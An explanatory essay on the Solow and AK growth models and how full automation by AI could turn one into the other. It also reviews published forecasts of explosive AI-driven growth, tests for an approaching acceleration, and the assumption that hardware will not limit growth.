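# Solow and AK growth models and the assumption that hardware will not hold back AI-driven growth

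## The Solow model and why saving alone cannot sustain growth

Economic growth is the increase over time in what an economy produces. It is usually measured by the change in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years, a period that included electrification, the car, the computer and the internet. Economists and AI developers disagree about whether AI could raise that rate to 10%, 30% or more.

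In the Solow model, growth that comes from adding machines and buildings runs out because there are only so many workers to use them. In the AK model, which describes an economy whose machines can do all the work, this growth can continue indefinitely. That result assumes that everything essential to production, including chips, electric power, robots and raw materials, multiplies along with the AI.

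### The forecasts and what they amount to

Some of the highest estimates of AI-driven growth come from people in the AI industry. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect several. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested in February 2026 that AI could bring growth of 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the coming decade could see growth of 30% a year or more.

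Formal models can produce figures just as large. Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) includes a table of published forecasts. It lists a March 2024 simulation by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which growth reaches about 18% a year if AI automates all work within 20 years. It also lists GATE, a model released by the research group Epoch AI in March 2025, which gives 30% a year by 2035 on its default settings. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he does not expect the US to average 30% over the next ten years. The lowest entry comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in April 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year. The highest and lowest entries differ by a factor of more than 400, which reflects different assumptions about how much work AI will take over and what happens to the economy when it does.

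Epoch AI defines "explosive growth" as growth above 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent world average. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments for and against such growth and judged it plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour.

Growth rates compound, so small-looking differences between them become enormous. An economy growing at rate g multiplies its income by (1 + g)^15 over 15 years:

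| Growth per year | Income after 15 years (today = 1) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 | 35 |
| 4.7% | 2.0 | 15 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| 15% | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 51 | 2.6 |

At 30% annual growth, an average income of $50,000 would become about $2.6 million in 15 years. Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer people will plausibly be in 15 years and then converting that into a growth rate. Doubling income in that time takes only 4.7% a year. A tenfold increase takes 16.6%, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. Moll and Imas's baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is 4 to 5% a year, because of the tasks they expect machines not to take over.

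*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms of a bet that Moll and Andrew Ho agreed in August 2026 with the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more before. Measuring from the earlier peak means that a recovery from a recession does not count. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000. At those odds, MacAskill's side is the better one to take only for someone who thinks the chance of such a rise is above 20%.

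Economists tend to agree with Moll. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that economists surveyed from October 2025 to February 2026 gave a 14% chance to its scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress and expected US GDP in 2030 to be close to its historical trend. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's in-house institute, works out three paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth in the mildest path, while growth reaches 15% a year in the most extreme.

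### Output, capital and labour

Robert Solow, an American economist, published his model in 1956, and versions of it are still standard undergraduate fare. It starts from a production function, a rule giving how much output an economy makes from given amounts of inputs. With Y for output, K for capital and L for labour:

Y = F(K, L)

Capital here means produced goods used to make other goods, such as machines, buildings and computer chips. It does not mean money. Its most important feature for growth is that it is accumulable, meaning that an economy can have more of it next year by setting aside part of this year's output. Labour is not accumulable in this way, because investing in factories does not produce more workers.

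*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic literature, lays out the usual assumptions about F. One is constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. The reasoning is that a country could copy each of its factories exactly, staff the copies with the same number of equally skilled people, and expect the copies to produce as much as the originals.

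The other assumption is that capital has diminishing returns, which means that its marginal product falls as capital grows while the number of workers stays the same. An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it. For example, a baker with one oven gains a lot from a second oven and less from a third, but a tenth would mostly go unused because there is still only one baker.

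A convenient formula with both properties is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Take α = 1/3. Doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2^(1/3) × 2^(2/3), which is exactly 2. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^(1/3), or 1.26. To double output through capital alone, the economy would need eight times as much of it.

The exponent α is also the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital. In competitive markets each input earns its marginal product, because a firm that paid less would lose the input to a rival and a firm that paid more would lose money. For the Cobb-Douglas function, capital's marginal product times the amount of capital equals α times output, so the owners of capital receive a fraction α of income and workers receive the remaining 1 − α. The traditional textbook value of α is one third,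 and Korinek and colleagues use 0.4 for the United States today.

### A worked example

Let labour stay at 1, so that output is simply Y = K^(1/3). Each year people save 25% of output and invest it in new capital. Each year, too, 5% of the existing capital wears out or goes out of date, which is depreciation. Writing s for the saving rate and δ for the depreciation rate:

change in capital = sY − δK = 0.25 × K^(1/3) − 0.05 × K

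Everything in the model follows from the race between those two terms.

| Capital | Output | Investment (25% of output) | Depreciation (5% of capital) | Net change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| 11.2 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.80 | −0.17 |

An economy that starts with one unit of capital adds 20% to its stock in the first year. By the time it has eight units, the same saving rate adds just over 1% a year. Growth slows because depreciation rises in proportion to capital, while investment rises in proportion to output, which grows more slowly than capital. At 11.2 units, investment equals depreciation. All saving then goes to replacing what wears out, so capital stays at 11.2 and output at 2.24. Economists call this the steady state. (It occurs where 0.25 × K^(1/3)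 = 0.05 × K, which gives K^(2/3) = 5 and K = 5^(3/2) ≈ 11.2.) An economy that begins with more capital, say 16 units, shrinks back to the same point because its saving does not cover depreciation.

At the steady state, one more unit of capital would add about 0.067 to output each year. A quarter of that, or 0.017, would go into new capital. But the extra unit loses 0.05 a year to wear, so the investment it adds is too small to replace what wears out, let alone expand the capital stock further.

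Saving more raises output but does not keep it growing. Suppose the saving rate doubles to 50%. In the first year investment is 1.12 and depreciation is 0.56, so capital grows by 5% and output by about 1.6%. After ten years output is growing by about 0.9% a year, and after fifty by less than 0.2%. Growth stops again once capital settles at 31.6 and output at 3.16, which is 41% higher than before. People end up consuming less than they used to, 1.58 (half of 3.16) rather than 1.68 (three quarters of 2.24).

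Even if people saved all their output and consumed nothing, output would settle at 4.47, only twice its original level.

The general formula for steady-state output, with labour at 1, is

Y = (s/δ)^(α/(1−α))

With a capital share α of 1/3, the exponent is 1/2, so doubling the saving rate raises steady-state output by about 41%. With a capital share of 0.4, the exponent is 2/3, and the same doubling raises it by 59%. A larger capital share therefore increases the effect of saving on output and lengthens the transition to the steady state, but output still levels off for any α below 1.

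### How easily capital replaces labour

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes a particular degree to which machines can replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. For the Cobb-Douglas function, σ is exactly 1.

When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and more of one is worth little without more of the other. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the extreme case, σ = 0, with left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are useless without right shoes to match. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. Production can then continue without one of them, and accumulating capital can in principle sustain growth by itself. The AK model takes this possibility to its limit.

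Solow's conclusion becomes harsher if capital and labour are complements. Take σ = 0.5, for which a simple version of the production function is

Y = 1 / (1/K + 1/L)

With labour fixed at 1, one unit of capital gives output of 0.5, nine units give 0.9, and 99 units give 0.99. Output never reaches 1 however much capital the economy has. This ceiling would exist even if machines lasted for ever, whereas the steady state in the Cobb-Douglas case arises because depreciation catches up with saving.

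In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that σ between capital and labour is currently no higher than 1 in the real economy, and the studies they cited in the original version put it well below 1. These estimates are based on existing machines and may not hold for machines that can do what workers do. Trammell and Korinek treat a rise in σ as one of the main ways that AI could change growth.

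### Where lasting growth comes from

Real economies have not come to rest, so something is missing from the example. What Solow's model adds is technology, in a form that makes each worker more effective. Write B for how much a worker can get done, and the production function becomes

Y = K^(1/3) × (BL)^(2/3)

The product BL is effective labour. If B doubles, each person does the work that two did before, so the effect on production is the same as doubling the workforce.

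If B grows by 2% a year while the number of workers stays the same, capital no longer settles at a fixed amount, because effective labour keeps growing and there is enough of it to use the new machines. The economy instead moves towards a path on which capital, output and effective labour all grow by 2% a year. On this path, investment has to replace the 5% of capital that wears out each year and also enlarge the stock by 2%, so sY = 0.07 × K. With saving at 25% of output, capital is about 3.6 times yearly output. This is close to the ratio of 3.5 that Korinek and colleagues use for the US economy without AI, along with depreciation of 5% and growth of 2%.

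Doubling the saving rate in this growing economy again moves output to a path 41% higher. Output grows faster than 2% while it climbs to that path, then returns to 2% growth. Saving changes the height of the path but not its steepness, which depends on how fast B grows. If the population is also growing, total output rises faster, but output per person still grows at the same rate as B.

In the Solow model, long-run growth per person depends on technology, even though capital grows too. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, uses a version in which technology multiplies the whole production function, Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α). Long-run growth per person is then g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of A. If A grows by 1.33% a year and α is one third, output per person grows by 2% a year. Technology directly contributes 1.33 percentage points of this. The other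 0.67 comes from extra capital, which people can build and maintain only because technology has raised output. If technology stopped improving, that 0.67 would gradually fall to zero as well.

Solow's model takes the growth of technology as given and does not explain it. Trammell and Korinek describe the causes of this growth as still highly uncertain. AI might contribute to it by speeding up research, separately from any effect it has through machines on the factory floor.

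### The facts the model fits

In 1957, a year after Solow's paper, the economist Nicholas Kaldor described two regularities in the records of Britain and the United States. Output per person grew at a roughly constant rate when averaged over long periods, and the division of income between workers and owners of capital also stayed roughly constant. Other industrial countries later showed the same pattern, and economists came to treat the "Kaldor facts" as a test for growth models. Solow's model passes this test because when B grows steadily, output per person does too, and the capital share stays constant.

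The second of these facts limits the kinds of growth possible in the model. If σ were above 1 and capital kept accumulating faster than labour, the capital share would rise towards 100%, which did not happen for most of the industrial era. If σ is below 1, the capital share falls when capital grows faster than effective labour. In the σ = 0.5 example above, it is 50% with one unit of capital, 10% with nine units and 1% with 99. For both growth and shares to be steady, effective labour has to keep pace with capital. Hirofumi Uzawa proved the general result in 1961. Steady growth of this kind requires technology that augments labour, except in the Cobb-Douglas case, where augmenting labour and augmenting capital are equivalent. In the 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek put the historical rate of labour-augmenting improvement at about 2% a year in developed countries. They suggest that technology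 has taken this direction because capital grows along with output and labour does not, so labour is usually scarcer, and inventions that make better use of the scarcer input tend to be more profitable.

The Solow model should count less against a forecast of 15 or 30% growth than it might appear to. Economists selected it because it agrees with the industrial era, so that agreement is weak evidence that the pattern will last. Trammell and Korinek similarly criticize their own profession for neglecting scenarios of accelerating growth, largely because economists habitually considered only models with constant growth. World output per person rose far more slowly before the Industrial Revolution than after it, so a change in how production works has altered the growth rate before.

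The model does show which kind of change would be needed. As long as people remain a necessary complement to machines, improving the machines mostly makes labour relatively scarcer and raises its share of income. The most natural guess about AI is that it improves machines in this way, with better software in the same hardware and more output from each data centre. In the earlier economy with σ = 0.5, 99 units of capital and one unit of labour, output is 0.99. Doubling the effectiveness of every machine raises output by about half a percent, while doubling the effectiveness of every worker nearly doubles it, to 1.96. The central question for Trammell and Korinek is therefore whether, and when, AI will let capital do labour's work well enough to drive growth on its own.

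## The AK model and how full automation leads to it

The baker's tenth oven goes unused because there is no tenth baker. If a machine could do the baker's job, the bakery could buy ten ovens and ten robot bakers and make ten times as much bread as with one of each. Robots are capital, like ovens, so investment can increase the number of both.

Economists describe an economy of this kind with the AK model:

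Y = A × K

Here A is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. The formula is the Cobb-Douglas function Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α) with α equal to 1, so labour drops out. It also follows from constant returns to scale when capital is the only input. Economists took up the AK model in the 1980s mainly because they wanted growth that could last without technological progress from outside the model, rather than to study automation.

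### How fast an AK economy grows

Capital changes each year by investment less depreciation, as in the Solow model. Putting AK in place of Y gives

change in capital = sAK − δK

Dividing by K turns this into a growth rate. Output is proportional to capital, so it grows at the same rate:

growth rate = sA − δ

The amount of capital no longer appears in the formula for the growth rate. Unlike in the Solow model, the thousandth machine adds as much output as the first, so growth never slows.

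Suppose capital is worth three years of output, which is close to the US figure. Each unit of capital produces a third of its value every year, so A is 1/3. With saving at 25% of output and depreciation at 5%, growth is 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 3.3% a year. Output doubles every 21 years and is about 26 times as high after a century. A Solow economy that started from the same point, with the same saving, a capital share of one third and no technological progress, would level off with output 29% above its starting level. The AK economy would pass that level in about eight years.

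So the AK model gives lasting growth, but 3.3% a year is nowhere near explosive. More saving helps much more than it does in the Solow model, because it raises the growth rate for good:

| Saving rate | Growth per year (A = 1/3, δ = 5%) |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0% |
| 25% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 11.7% |
| 75% | 20.0% |
| 100% | 28.3% |

An economy that saves less than 15% of its output shrinks, because its machines wear out faster than it replaces them. Even an economy that invested all its output would grow by slightly less than 30% a year. Reaching 30% with an ordinary saving rate of 25% would require an A of 1.4, which means that capital produces output equal to its own value in under nine months. Whether A could rise that far depends largely on how far the price of machines that replace workers falls.

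Suppose that output is Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3) and that a robot costing one unit of capital can do one unit of labour. As robots multiply, human workers become a negligible part of the workforce. Output is then highest when owners put a third of their capital into equipment and two thirds into robots. Each unit of capital produces (1/3)^(1/3) × (2/3)^(2/3), or about 0.53, units of output, and this is the value of A. Adding only equipment or only robots still brings diminishing returns, but adding both in proportion does not. With A at 0.53, the economy grows by 8.2% a year. If each robot costs twice as much, A falls to 0.33 and growth to 3.3%.

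Machines also have to be able to make machines. Trammell and Korinek summarize a 2017 model by the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray in which robots can do all the work of producing ordinary goods. If making robots still requires people, robots raise the limit on output but don't remove it. The economy grows as in the AK model only if a robot making robots, given plenty of other capital, can produce more than one robot to replace itself. Mookherjee and Ray call this the von Neumann singularity condition, after John von Neumann's work on self-replicating machines.

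### Automating one task after another

Machines have so far taken over work piece by piece. The economist Joseph Zeira published a model of this process in 1998, and Aghion and colleagues use a version in which production consists of many tasks. People do each task until someone works out how to automate it, and then machines do it. Combining all the tasks gives the familiar function Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), but α now measures the share of tasks that machines can do, weighted by their importance. Automation therefore raises α, and when machines can do every task, α reaches 1 and the Solow model becomes the AK model.

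Growth speeds up well before that point, because a higher α raises the long-run growth rate per person, g/(1 − α). When better technology raises output by 1%, steady saving eventually raises the capital stock by 1% as well. That extra capital adds another α% to output, which pays for more capital, and so on. The total is 1 + α + α² + …, which equals 1/(1 − α). With technology improving by 1% a year:

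| Capital's exponent α | Long-run growth per person |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5% |
| 1/2 | 2% |
| 2/3 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 20% |

Increases in α add more to growth as α approaches 1. Raising α from one third to 0.8 adds 3.5 percentage points to growth, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 10.

These are long-run rates, though, and growth takes a very long time to reach the high ones. Suppose α jumps to 0.9 while capital is still worth three years of output, with saving at 25% and depreciation at 5%. Output grows by 4% a year at first, 6.3% after 50 years and 8% after 100, gradually approaching 10%. A forecast for the 2030s that just put 0.9 into the formula would be much too high, at least on these assumptions.

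Zeira's model also fits the historical record poorly. Automation has been under way since the Industrial Revolution, so the model implies that the growth rate and the capital share should both have been rising since then. For most of the twentieth century, neither did. Aghion and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo: people invent new tasks about as quickly as machines take over old ones. In that case, α stays constant despite continuing automation.

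Another explanation is that tasks are complements. The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that when automation makes a task cheaper, people buy enough more of it to keep its share of spending the same. If tasks are complements, people buy less than that, so the automated tasks' share of income shrinks and the remaining human tasks hold growth back. Aghion and colleagues show that the economy can then automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year forever and still settle into steady growth with a capital share of around one third.

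Aghion and colleagues describe an exception, which they credit to Restrepo. If automation is fast enough relative to saving, people cannot build machines as quickly as new uses for them appear. Capital then becomes the scarce input, its share of income approaches 100%, and the economy behaves as in the AK model even though the tasks are complements.

### Making machines better substitutes for people

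The other way to get from Solow to AK is to change σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, rather than the list of tasks. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, centred his analysis on this approach in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He examined what it would take for rapid progress in computing to cause a similar acceleration in the whole economy.

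For σ = 2, a simple production function is Y = (√K + √L)². With labour kept at 1, the results are very different from those for σ = 0.5:

| Capital | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 2 | Output per unit of capital, σ = 2 | Capital share, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 4.00 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 121 | 1.21 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 10,201 | 1.02 | 99% |

Returns to capital also diminish in the σ = 2 economy, but they never fall below one unit of output per machine a year, which is what each machine would produce with no workers. Once capital is plentiful, labour hardly matters and output is close to A × K, where A is that minimum of one. Growth lasts only if the saving rate times A exceeds the depreciation rate, so an elasticity above 1 is not enough by itself.

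Trammell and Korinek give a simple rule for how this changes growth. It compares the growth rate of labour-augmenting technology with the rate that capital accumulation could sustain alone, which is sA − δ after depreciation. The economy grows at the lower of the two rates if σ is below 1 and at the higher if σ is above 1. With rates of 2% for technology and 3.3% for capital, moving σ from below 1 to above 1 would alone raise long-run growth from 2% to 3.3%. This would be a historic change in how the economy works, but on these numbers it would not look dramatic in any single year.

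Nordhaus's version divides inputs into "information capital", which improves quickly, and labour, which includes everything else, even energy and raw materials. An elasticity above 1 in this model therefore means that computing can replace physical inputs as well as people, which matters for whether hardware would hold back growth. Nordhaus recognises that this is a strong condition, writing that "the economy does not run on bits alone".

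Nordhaus also looked at demand. If people spent a growing share of their income on goods whose production improves quickly, overall growth would rise towards the rate in those industries but not beyond it, so demand alone cannot produce an ever-accelerating economy. The 2017 draft of his paper used US data on 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929 and found a slight shift in the opposite direction. Goods with the fastest price declines had slightly falling shares of spending, which reduced consumption growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year.

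### When the machines keep improving

So far A has stayed fixed in the AK economy. If technology goes on improving after full automation, output grows both because there is more capital and because each unit of it produces more. With A rising at rate g:

growth rate = g + sA − δ

The first and last terms are constant, but A is now growing, so the growth rate rises every year. Aghion and colleagues write the formula as g + sA, without the depreciation term. They call this a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate increases without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. That requires stronger feedback, such as from machines that also do the research.

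In the Solow model, steady technological progress gives steady growth. In a fully automated economy the same progress gives accelerating growth, because no scarce labour is left to absorb the benefit of better machines. But the acceleration can be slow. The next table starts at the moment of full automation, with A at 1/3, saving at 25% and depreciation at 5%:

| Yearly improvement in A | Growth at full automation | Approximate years until growth reaches 30% |
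|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 140 |
| 2% | 5.3% | 70 |
| 5% | 8.3% | 26 |
| 10% | 13.3% | 12 |

The word "explosion" describes where the growth rate eventually goes, not how soon it gets there. At the historical pace of technological progress, growth in the first decades of a Type I explosion would be 5 or 6% a year, and people living through it might reasonably attribute it to a long boom. Forecasts of 30% growth within about a decade of full automation require either much faster progress in A or a much higher initial A.

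Nordhaus's simulation starts earlier, while labour still matters. He holds the number of workers constant, sets σ at 1.25 and lets the productivity of capital improve by 10% a year. Growth takes about 70 years to become enormous, partly because σ is only a little above 1, so capital's share of income climbs slowly. Wages rise too, and by year 80 they are growing by 200% a year, although almost all income goes to the owners of capital. Workers gain because σ is finite, so more machines still make each worker somewhat more productive. That effect would disappear if machines were perfect substitutes for people.

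It is hard to judge whether 10% a year is a fair assumption. It looks cautious for computers, since the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, according to Nordhaus. But it looks very fast for trucks and buildings, and the formula applies the same rate of improvement to the whole capital stock.

### Machines that improve by being used

In Nordhaus's model, A grows by assumption. In *Data-Driven Automation* (June 2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia derive this growth from production itself. They start from the premise that AI systems learn from data about how people and machines do particular jobs, and that doing the jobs generates this data.

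In the model, each task goes to whichever of capital or labour does it more cheaply. Each unit of a task performed adds to the stock of data about that task, and this data does not wear out as machines do. Capital's productivity in the task rises with the stock of data raised to a power η between 0 and 1, so more data always raises productivity, but by less and less.

Farboodi and colleagues first hold capital fixed, which they say might approximate a period when supply chains prevent computing power from expanding rapidly. If tasks are complements, machines end up doing essentially all of them, because the value of automating the remaining ones keeps rising. However, the last tasks take extremely long to automate. The share that people still do falls as a power of time. For illustration, it could be 10% after ten years, 1% after a hundred and 0.1% after a thousand.

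When people can invest in more capital, the outcome changes completely. The economy comes to resemble an AK economy in which A depends on past production. If A rises in proportion to output raised to some power ω, then capital grows at a rate of roughly

s × Y^ω − δ

and this rate increases as output does. More output yields more data, which makes capital more productive and pays for more of it, and that produces still more output. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output then becomes infinite within a finite time, which is a Type II explosion. Either data or capital accumulating alone would give only finite growth.

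Their result does not require two of Nordhaus's conditions: steady exogenous improvement in A, and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) that starts above 1. Machines and workers are perfect substitutes within any single task, so the economy gradually loses its dependence on labour as machines take over more tasks.

The proof shows only that output becomes infinite at some finite date, which could be far away. In the economy used above, where A starts at 1/3, output becomes infinite after about 165 years if A increases by 7% each time output doubles (ω = 0.1), and after 18 years if A increases by 41% with each doubling (ω = 0.5). No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so some assumption of the model has to fail before then, and the interesting question is which one fails first.

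One candidate is the link from data to productivity. Farboodi and colleagues base it on the finding that the errors of AI models fall predictably with more training data. They assume that productivity in a task is inversely proportional to the error, or to some power of it, and acknowledge that this is a substantial assumption. If some error remained no matter how much data there was, A would stop rising and growth would settle at the ordinary AK rate. The supply of capital is another candidate. The same feedback from data gives very slow automation when the stock of machines is fixed and infinite output when the stock can grow, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether people can build the hardware.

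### Tests for an approaching acceleration

These models have observable consequences. If an economy were moving towards AK growth, capital would be earning a rising share of income and productivity would be speeding up, probably some time before growth reached 20 or 30%. Nordhaus proposed six tests along these lines and applied them to US data. In his 2017 draft the results were:

| Sign of an approaching acceleration | Result |
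|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Unclear, with estimates close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No: it was about 1% a year in 2000–2014, far below its peak in the 1950s |
| The capital share is rising | Yes, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but from a low level |
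| Industries outside information technology show unexplained productivity gains | No |

The last test addresses a common complaint that official statistics miss much of what computers contribute. If the statistics understated improvements in computing equipment, the industries that use it should appear to become more productive for no visible reason. Nordhaus found no broad sign of that.

For the two positive results, he also estimated how far off the acceleration might be. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when the capital share passes 80%. At the recent rate of increase, the United States would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would need more than a century to become dominant. Nordhaus calls the projection primitive. It extends old trends in a straight line, so it could not account for a technology that broke them. Trammell and Korinek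 report that, as of 2020, he judged that the evidence on balance did not support an approaching acceleration.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which the lab updates monthly, provides a more recent set of tests. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and drops the others, two of them because the data are poor. It drops the ratio of capital to output because growth models differ on which way the ratio should move. In an AK economy the ratio is 1/A, so it falls as machines improve, whereas Nordhaus looked for a rise in capital measured by what it can do.

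In the July 2026 update, the lab found no decisive evidence of a transformation. It rated six of its 12 indicators neutral, including output growth and both measures of productivity growth. Four showed mild evidence, including electricity generation and real interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer soon. The other two, the capital share and the share of software and research in business assets, showed strong evidence.

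Those two strong ratings are weaker than they sound because the lab compares recent values with what would have been normal if each indicator's trend had gone flat in 2010. A share that had been rising slowly for decades and kept rising can therefore count as strong evidence, and the lab describes both indicators as continuing their historical trends. A slow rise in the capital share is consistent with the early part of Nordhaus's simulation, but also with many other explanations. Nordhaus noted that measurement problems and housing might account for some of the rise.

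Productivity is the most disputed of the indicators. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued in February 2026 that the productivity take-off from AI had become visible. According to Fortune (2026), his evidence was that US job growth in 2025 had been revised from 584,000 to 181,000. The economy had still expanded, so each worker must have produced more. The economist Torsten Slok, whom Fortune also cites, saw no sign of AI in the statistics on employment, productivity or inflation. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects more specifically that productivity accelerated in the 1990s because output did, while in the recent episode hours worked have been falling. CSIS compares this with 2009, when the United States was in recession.

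Falling hours do not rule out automation, since machines that replace workers would also reduce hours. But output growth should also be speeding up in an economy moving towards AK growth, and by the Stanford lab's measure, it was still about its historical average in July 2026.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) look for better evidence on σ in a preliminary paper, *Is Software Eating the World?*, by studying how firms respond as AI gets cheaper. If AI capital and labour are substitutes, firms should buy so much more AI that its share of income rises relative to labour's. If they are complements, AI's relative share should fall. Their results are mixed, which they consider consistent with essential tasks where AI does not yet relieve the bottleneck and with firms that have not reorganized to use it. They also warn that a few leading AI companies dominate the data, so even a well-measured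 σ might describe those companies rather than the wider economy.

The Stanford lab's most direct indicator for the AK model traces spending back through the supply chain. When someone buys a computer, part of the price pays the manufacturer's workers and part pays the owners of its machines, and the same is true of each supplier of parts and materials. The lab calculates what share of the total ends up going to capital. A figure of 100% would mean that machines were making more machines with no human labour at any stage, as Y = AK describes. In July 2026 the figure for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest figure for any industry was below the level it had reached earlier in the century.

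## What it means to assume that hardware is not a bottleneck

The AK model combines all capital, including chips, robots, power plants, mines and warehouses, into a single quantity, K. In the model's equation for capital growth, investing one unit of output raises K by one unit in the same year, in whatever form the economy needs.

Assuming that hardware is not a bottleneck means that output can be turned into chips as easily as into walls, that the price of each stays the same however much people buy, and that new capital starts work at once. Solow's model makes the same simplifications, but they do little harm there, because more expensive or slower-built power plants would lower the path of output without changing its long-run growth rate. In an AK economy, the rate at which hardware multiplies is the growth rate, so any error about the cost of hardware leads to an error in the growth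 forecast.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) weigh faster growth from AI against the risk that AI causes human extinction, and they state this assumption explicitly. They list energy, the electric grid, cooling and the limits to shrinking chips as things that could slow progress. They then assume, "like in the Solow or AK models", that energy and the hardware computing needs will be plentiful enough not to hold growth back, partly because investment could remove some of these limits.

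### Inside the letter K

Suppose an AI system needs $1 of chips and $1 of supporting infrastructure, such as the building, cooling and power supply. If chips become ten times cheaper and nothing else does, a system costs $1.10 instead of $2, so the same investment buys about 1.8 times as many systems. Even free chips would only double the number. Someone who measured K in chips alone would therefore badly overestimate how fast it could grow.

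Growth can last even if some inputs stay fixed, though. In *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, Rebelo (1990) showed that an economy needs only a "core" of capital goods that it can produce with constant returns to scale, using only inputs that people can accumulate. In his basic model, one industry makes capital goods using only capital, and another makes consumer goods using capital and land. The amount of land affects how much people consume but not how fast consumption grows. If capital's exponent in the consumer industry is 0.9 and the capital stock grows by 20% a year, consumption grows by 18% a year.

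Rebelo's condition also rules out relying indirectly on an input in fixed supply. A factory might make robots with no human workers and no scarce materials on site, but it still fails the condition if its copper comes from a refinery that depends on something in fixed supply. The whole chain of suppliers has to be able to reproduce itself. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an online analysis revised in May 2026, models this chain explicitly by replacing K with 398 US industries that supply one another.

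Meeting the condition makes lasting growth possible but does not determine its speed. An economy whose core doubled every 50 years would meet the condition. A forecast of explosive growth needs the stronger assumption that people can turn output into every kind of hardware that production requires, cheaply and quickly enough for the whole stock to grow by about 30% a year. It must also assume that they can keep doing this as they buy more hardware each year.

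### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument that automation leads to explosive growth by multiplying machines looks like this:

| Premise | About physical inputs? | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all the thinking that production requires | No | People remain a scarce complement to machines |
| Machines under AI control can do all the physical work | Yes | Manual workers remain a scarce complement |
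| The hardware that replaces a worker costs little compared with what it produces | Yes | Growth may last but be slow, or never start |
| The price does not rise much when everyone buys at once | Yes | Extra investment buys less and less hardware |
| New hardware is ready soon after people pay for it | Yes | Each round of growth takes longer |
| Energy, materials and sites can expand along with the machines | Yes | Growth slows, or output reaches a ceiling |
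| People invest enough of their output | No | Output goes to consumption, and hardware grows slowly or shrinks |

Most of these premises concern physical inputs. Better AI models directly affect whether machines can do the thinking, and partly determine whether robots can do the physical work. They affect the other premises only as far as AI can improve engineering, mining and construction.

The *catchup growth technical note* from Coefficient Giving, a US grant-making organization, states the condition as part of the formula. Full automation gives AK growth if neither human work nor any other fixed factor limits production. The size of the take-off then depends on investment, depreciation and whether land, energy or materials run short.

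A calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, shows how several physical premises can hide in one number. They use the production function Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, but let L include AI systems as well as people. Investment then goes partly into ordinary capital and partly into AI workers, each of which costs c dollars. Ignoring depreciation and using US figures for capital and the workforce, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

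c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the saving rate. To estimate c, they take a best guess of the computing power of a human brain, 10^15 operations a second, and price it at the cost of AI chips and electricity in 2023. This gives about $15,000, at which a saving rate of 20% is enough for explosive growth.

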